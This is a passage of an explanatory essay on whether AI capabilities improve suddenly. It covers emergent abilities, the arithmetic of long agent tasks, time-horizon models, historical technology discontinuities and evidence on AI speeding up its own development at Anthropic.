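Models probably struggle with typing errors for the same reason they used to struggle with the letters in "strawberry". Developers have split text into tokens since GPT-2, and a misspelled word reaches the model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. The other weaknesses involve judging what the user is asking. The model has to notice that a riddle is not the famous one it resembles, that the user's hint is wrong, or that these agents don't need a disguise. Nothing in the prompt indicates when the model should check, and developers can't easily write an automatic test for every case where it should.

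Neither cause guarantees that a weakness will last. A developer could remove the first cause in one new model by replacing tokens with single letters, though the model would need more computing time. The second cause may shrink gradually as models learn to check their own work, as Sotala came to think they might, or it may persist because real requests are so varied. A failure's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last, because it mostly reflects how long developers have kept the same design or lacked a good way to train against the problem.

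## Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

A model's failure at a task today offers little reassurance, because the next model may succeed at it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than guessing on a test and larger models did far better.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Scores stay flat as the computing power used in training increases, then climb steeply past some threshold. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion for the same test, so the threshold depends on the family of models as well as on the task. Better training data can lower the threshold.

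The Word in Context test, one of their cases, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the network's design, which processes text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that works in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model trained with about eight times as much computing power, later beat chance with the one-directional design, so doing better than chance didn't require a different design.

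An ability that appears suddenly on such a graph may still develop gradually over time. If training computing power grows 4.5-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, an eightfold increase takes about 17 months. But outsiders see only the models that companies release. If one model falls just below the threshold and the next well above it, all of the improvement happens between two releases.

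### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that language models improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose a model must write an answer of L digits, gets each digit right with probability p, and earns a point only if every digit is right. If mistakes on different digits are independent, then

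chance of a point = p^L

On a question with a five-digit answer, a model that gets 30% of digits right gets all five right 0.2% of the time. That rises to 3% at 50% per digit, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1 and 0.25. A small test exaggerates how sudden the improvement looks, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

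Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by testing the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many digits would have to change to correct it, the apparent jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance. They also examined the cases other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these cases relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures, which gave credit only for matching the right answer exactly or only for ranking the right option first. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

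Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores were still close to chance. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring only partly explained the results, because it did not show why the scores rose when they did.

Later work found some sudden gains that remain even when performance is scored on a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large multiple-choice exams, using copies saved at different points in training. One such measure, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, began to improve only after their training loss had fallen below a certain level.

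The finding by Schaeffer and colleagues helps forecasters, because a finer measure can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score hides. It matters less to someone who needs the correct sum, since an answer with one wrong digit is as useless as one with four. An ability can therefore become useful suddenly even if it improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, leaves open whether such an ability should count as emergent.

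*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before calling a gain sudden, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for changes inside the network that come before the visible gain. The argument from failures usually rests on tests that used none of these checks. A model can score zero on a pass-or-fail test whether it is nowhere near passing or almost able to pass.

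### Luck and attention during training

Training starts from random parameters, so two networks of the same size can turn out differently even if they learn from the same data. To study how much this matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network 200 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

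At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not, with few in between. Once networks were big enough to learn the task, the probability of ending up in the successful group rose fairly gradually with size. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

Companies can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so they usually see only one draw from this distribution. Suppose the chance of learning some skill is 30% for one generation of models and 70% for the next (invented figures). With one model from each generation, there is a 49% chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. That result would look like a threshold, even though the odds had changed only moderately. A single model's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because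 the same training with a different random seed might have succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required form. A model three times larger learned this every time. This part of the study is therefore better evidence of luck in learning a test's format than in learning to reason.

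*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when it gains an ability. Language models contain attention heads, which determine how much information the network takes from each earlier token when it processes the current one. To continue a repeated sequence, for instance, some heads must find where the sequence occurred before and copy what came next.

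The researchers tested five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from 154 points in training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. In the training runs they examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, consecutive copies are less than 1% of the run apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create these jumps.

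Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the copy that had just gained the ability and imposed them on the previous copy. Changing 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed, though a test of its output would have shown only that it failed.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggested why such patterns take so long to learn. When the relevant information sat in a long sequence, training made no progress for 10,000 steps. The network learned the same task almost at once when the researchers steered its attention heads towards that information.

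The researchers point out that all their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were elementary. Nobody has shown that an ability such as planning a research project arrives the same way in a model hundreds of times larger.

Their results also explain why a model can learn single skills abruptly without improving abruptly overall. Its overall training loss falls smoothly, probably because the model learns many skills at different times and the small jumps average out. For general ability to jump, the model would have to gain many skills at once, which could happen if they all depended on one missing ability. Noticing and fixing mistakes is a plausible candidate, because nearly every long task depends on it.

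### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and mistakes are independent. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^50. This is the same formula as for the five-digit answer, with more steps.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
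| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 1.1 |

An agent that gets 90% of the steps right is useless for the whole job. At 95%, it can be useful if a computer can check the result, as with code that must pass tests, because 13 attempts may cost less than a programmer's time. If a person has to review every attempt, it probably isn't worth using. At 99%, the agent finishes the job more than half the time, and an employer might start to rearrange work around it but still wouldn't let it make payments unsupervised.

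Suppose an agent's error rate per step on a 50-step task halves every year, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who tested only the whole task in the first year would have seen almost nothing but failures and might have concluded that the agent lacked the ability. They could have forecast roughly when the agent would become useful if they had recorded its error rate on single steps.

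But such a forecast needs precise measurements. An agent that is 98% reliable per step finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time, compared with 60.5% at 99%, and telling the two apart takes many hundreds of observed steps. It also isn't always clear what the steps are. The hardest part of writing a research proposal may be choosing the question, and doing well on the other 49 steps does not make up for a bad choice.

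The calculation also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Real agents can run a test, see it fail and try again. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 80% of those mistakes, only 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing rises from 7.7% to 60.5%, although it is no better at doing any step the first time. Measurements of first attempts alone would not show this improvement.

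Better error correction is one of the more realistic ways a jump could happen on many tasks at once. It might come from post-training or from a harness that checks the work, and it would help with programming, office work and research. But an agent can fix only the mistakes it recognises, and a misunderstood request is usually harder to recognise than a failed test.

### Ord's half-life

Researchers can rarely count the steps in real work, but METR's data on how long tasks take people offer a substitute. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

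success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

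Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. METR measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from that, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. Claude could complete some tasks that took people most of a day, yet it was unreliable on tasks that took them half an hour.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data with a more flexible curve. Hamilton's version can be written as

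success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for the AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, so the risk may fall because the attempts that survive the first hour are mostly on the easier tasks, rather than because agents become more careful.

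With k at 0.6, Opus 4.5's predicted 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, still longer than the measured 27. Ord had expected a lower k for this model to explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

The choice of curve affects how sudden progress on a long task will look. The table shows the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task as an agent's 50% horizon grows.

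| 50% horizon | Constant risk of failure | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the first two doublings take about seven months. Over that time, the agent in Ord's original model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it a quarter of the time. In the revised model, it starts at a 9% success rate and improves more gradually, so a reasonably large test would give earlier warning. The trend in horizons is steady in both cases.

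High reliability takes longer to reach under the revised model. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks needs about 6 more doublings to complete 99% of them under the original model and about 10 under the revised one. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the wait is just under two years under the original model and just over three under the revised one. Even this difference is uncertain, because METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's, which would shorten the wait to less than two years. Ord concludes that nobody really knows these agents' 99% horizons, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

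### Have the best models jumped?

A composite index is better than any single test for judging whether the leading models as a group have jumped in capability. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, so a sudden gain on one of them should have a limited effect on the index.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen linearly, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

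Progress can speed up without a sudden jump. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year. If a new model adds 16 points overnight, that jump equals two years of earlier progress, and everybody notices. If the index instead starts rising by 15 points a year, after three months it is less than 2 points above the old trend, which is smaller than the uncertainty in many models' scores. After three years it is 21 points above the old trend, or more than two and a half years ahead. That is a larger gain over the trend than the 16-point jump, even though the index never rose suddenly.

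Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to distinguish a one-off jump in AI ability from faster improvement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. For three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models began higher, which indicates a one-off jump, and also rose two to three times as fast.

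The jump seems to have been small by the standards of this debate. In the index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the old trend of 8 points a year, the gain would have been about 2 points, so the excess was about 4 points, or half a year of ordinary progress. That figure is rough, because the 90% confidence interval for o1-mini alone runs from 133 to 138.

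The fourth measure did not speed up. It came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up give heavy weight to mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

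Progress in AI sped up enough that people who had extended the trend of 2023 would have underestimated the models of 2025, but the best models did not suddenly leap years ahead. The change came from a new training approach that human researchers developed, so it did not depend on AI that could program its own successor. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had about doubled by October 2026, which would also be a faster trend rather than a sudden leap.

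The best recent candidate for a more abrupt jump is in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that two models released in spring 2026 exceeded its trends for cyber tasks. Marcus thought the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview was misplaced and argued that the model was near the existing trend.

METR's figures are consistent with his view. Mythos had a horizon of about 16 hours, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the average growth rate since GPT-4, that gain would take about two months, which is about how far apart the two models appeared. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its test could have missed a larger gain.

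The two findings are compatible, because a model can be ordinary on a broad set of tasks and exceptional at breaking into computers. A jump in hacking ability alone would still matter a great deal to anyone defending a network. Two models are too few to show whether cyber ability jumped once or began to improve faster.

### How common jumps have been in other technologies

AI has a short record, so AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier an advance came than the previous trend predicted.

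The researchers examined 38 trends, in areas such as bridges, ships, explosives and chess programs, and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it. Only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

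Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. But many of the trends cover centuries, and these discontinuities occurred at an average rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year. Even this rate is probably too high for technologies in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

These rates are a weak basis for forecasting AI, because the result depends heavily on whether they are counted per year or per data point. Taken per year, they give a 0.2% chance of a large jump in any one trend within two years. The researchers also found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. If an AI index sets five new records a year, that rate gives about a 13% chance within two years. The per-data-point method may overestimate the chance, since frequently broken records tend to be broken by small amounts. The per-year method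 ignores how much faster AI is moving than, say, the height of buildings.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings by a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a crossing record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They then beat the fastest passenger ships by a factor of about four. Somebody could have predicted this jump by following aeroplanes' speed and range, but not by following only the crossing record. Similarly, steady gains in an AI's reliability may suddenly become enough for it to finish a long task.

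The history of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, shows why it is risky to claim that a jump is impossible. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that temperature, and a year later another exceeded 90 kelvin. This jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. People who relied on a respected theory were wrong about the limit, and a list of failed tests is a much weaker reason to expect one.

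Progress also tended to speed up when a trend jumped. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened on a small scale with reasoning models.

Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the curve used to predict it. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which Grace uses as a substitute for ships in general, fit a curve that was already accelerating, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Similarly, an AI model that looks like a jump against the 2023 trend may be ordinary against the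 2025 trend.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by more than ten years' progress. Chess program ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 helped start the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

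These cases support people who expect AI to improve without enormous leaps, but AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, which is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. A model that arrived three years early would transform the industry but would not have been counted. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 150 points. The index rose by only about 17 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

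## Does weak programming rule out AI that speeds up its own development?

Programming failures matter so much to the argument against sudden jumps because its fourth step is that a jump would require AI that can program its own successor. This step is plausible only for a speed-up that AI itself drives, since human researchers could cause other kinds of jump.

AI would speed up its own development by taking over parts of ordinary research work. Researchers at an AI company think of a change to the training method, write the code, train small models with and without the change, study the results, and use whatever works in the next large training run. Agents can do some of these steps. If they write the code in an hour instead of a day, the company can test more ideas each month. The next model then comes sooner or is better, and it can take over more of the work.

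AI can start speeding up its own development before any agent can do the whole job. METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic partly because the company's argument missed the possibility that AI research might accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. An agent that fails half its assignments can still save time if people notice the failures quickly and do those jobs themselves.

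### The work that stays with people

The time saved depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work go s times faster and leaves the rest as it was. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the whole job would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

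| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to that scenario, and its author expects slower progress. The law is a good reason to doubt very large speed-ups while people still do a fixed part of the work. But AI could double the overall pace by speeding up little more than half of the work.

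Anthropic reported that its contributors merged (accepted into the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he says that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. He warns that some colleagues disagree and that no one else has checked his math.

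A reader of Kwa's note considered the strictest case, in which each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase would mean either that the other work had taken no more than an eighth of their time, which is unlikely, or that much of the new code needs less thought per line than the old. Another comment describes the second possibility, in which faster coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

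### Diminishing returns

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. For AI to keep speeding up its own development, its ability to add research effort therefore has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

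Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who study whether AI could set off an explosion in software progress, express this contest as a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling efficiency means getting the same ability from half the computing power. If r is 2, doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by four, and if r is 0.5, it multiplies efficiency by about 1.4.

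Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and more efficient software produces proportionally more research effort. After each doubling of efficiency, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

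| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress keeps speeding up without more chips or people if r is above 1. Below 1, it slows down even though AI does all the work, so full automation would not guarantee a runaway. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, so the first few would look much like steady progress.

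If r is 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and they published their conclusions on 5 November.

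Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its staff saw at Anthropic, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on agents, and staff surveys. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

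METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

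METR's estimate relies partly on models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR included newer models.

METR then looked for the cause. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. The timing also suggests that AI was the cause, because progress sped up in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code unsupervised for hours.

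METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. On that estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The two figures could still both be roughly right. If half of the work that sets the company's pace went 12 times as fast, and the other half, waiting for experiments and interpreting them, went no faster, the company would move about 1.8 times as fast.

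METR's finding about autonomy matters most for the fourth step. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. One said that colleagues found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Staff also described early signs of more independent contributions.

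If METR is right, AI has already contributed most of a large speed-up in building its successor, even though it cannot build that successor itself. The fourth step rules out this combination.

### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Its full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

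The redactions make the 80% figure harder to check than the 1.9. METR published the test scores behind the 1.9 and tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every variation gave a rate of about double. The 80% depends on METR's reasons for crediting AI, most of which it could not publish.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model of agents, argues that a one-off gain from Claude Mythos makes the scores appear to be rising faster than they will continue to rise. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring such a gain. When the gain falls in the middle of a short series, it makes a straight line fitted to the series steeper. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 14, and one large model adds a further 5 points. The year's total of 19 points looks like 1.9 times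 the old rate, although the lasting rate is 1.4 times. After allowing for Mythos, Ord estimates about 1.4 times. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rebut his argument, since computing power can grow at its usual average rate and still increase in large steps.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR does say the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers can't judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

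The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for such a problem in public data. He expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

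Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also pays for researchers, data, experiments and running its agents. If it doubled its pace by spending far more on agents every few months, AI would still have done the work, but the acceleration might stop when the budget stopped growing. METR had data on headcount and agent spending, but Anthropic kept the details out of the public version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better agents rather than more of them.

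All of these figures are for tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may not have doubled, according to the news agency AP. METR also thought it might have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there were signs that some rates had risen further in recent months.

Anthropic later made a similar claim about itself. Its safety policy sets a threshold at making two years of progress in one year, a factor of 2. In August the company said it was below that, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. A company about to sell shares has a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, but Anthropic had been reporting lower figures until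 then.

Anthropic seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2 on checkable tasks, and AI probably accounts for a good part of the speedup. Even the lower figure would count against the fourth step.

### Engineering without research judgment

AI's record is weaker when agents have to do research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

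Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly, although they also know the subject best. But the agents in these cases could write and run the code, and their research still wasn't good enough. This matters because the fourth step depends on the assumption that weak programming is what keeps AI from doing AI research.

In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, each model could spend $10,000 on improving the record. At the human rate of about $2,500 for each 1% off the record, that would have bought roughly 4%, but the best model managed 1.5%. If it spent the full $10,000, its improvements cost nearly three times as much as people's.

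A high price would not by itself stop a company from using agents. Anthropic can run a thousand more agents within a week if it has the chips, whereas it can't hire a thousand more expert researchers that quickly. When researchers are scarce, results from agents may be worth buying even at three times what human work would cost. But the high price limits how much AI can speed up its own development, because chips that are running agents aren't available for experiments.

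Poor code quality also creates extra work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Someone has to find those bad changes, and that work grows with the amount of code the agents produce.

### Is the loop sustaining itself?

AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress. A better word processor speeds up the writing of software, including word processors, but it doesn't lead to ever-faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed.

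Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The training needed to match GPT-2, for example, has become 700 times more efficient since 2019. Efficiency affects later research directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also has an indirect effect, since better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

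a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries, b is the effect of AI ability on new discoveries, and c is the effect of efficiency on AI ability.

Suppose a is 0.3 and c is 0.6 (invented figures). If b is 0.8, the total is 0.78, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.02, and the loop just sustains itself, even though the AI has only become somewhat more useful to researchers.

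Several shortages could lower b. If agents are bad at choosing experiments, the supply of human judgment limits progress. Agents may also think of experiments faster than the company's chips can run them, or need more computing time to operate than the company can provide. A shortage of data or of computing power for training would weaken c instead. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in this conclusion.

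Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate with real data. By their calculation, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents at about 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. These gains compound, so over 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace, 9% per point makes research 3.3 times as productive, compared with seven times at 15%.

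The 9% could be too high because it relies on people's own estimates of their productivity. In a separate METR survey (2026), respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated AI's help. However, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

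Cunningham and colleagues published in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. The two results are compatible because METR asked how much faster progress had become and how much of that was due to AI, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the gain would keep growing by itself. A company could move twice as fast because of AI and then stay at that speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number modelled on the one epidemiologists use to predict whether an outbreak will grow. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so a steady trend doesn't prove that the loop is too weak to keep growing by itself.

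The loop may also improve AI at only some things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Agents could become very good at the narrow ones and still misread a manager's email. If narrow abilities were enough to keep the loop going, AI's everyday failures wouldn't stop it. But if finding new kinds of algorithm requires broad judgment, the loop would stall once agents ran out of improvements that tests can easily measure.

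### The delay between generations

*Foom seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to doubt an explosion. "Foom" is slang for AI that improves itself to enormous ability in a very short time. A language model cannot rewrite itself overnight, because developers usually have to train a new network to get a much better one, and training takes weeks or months on many chips.

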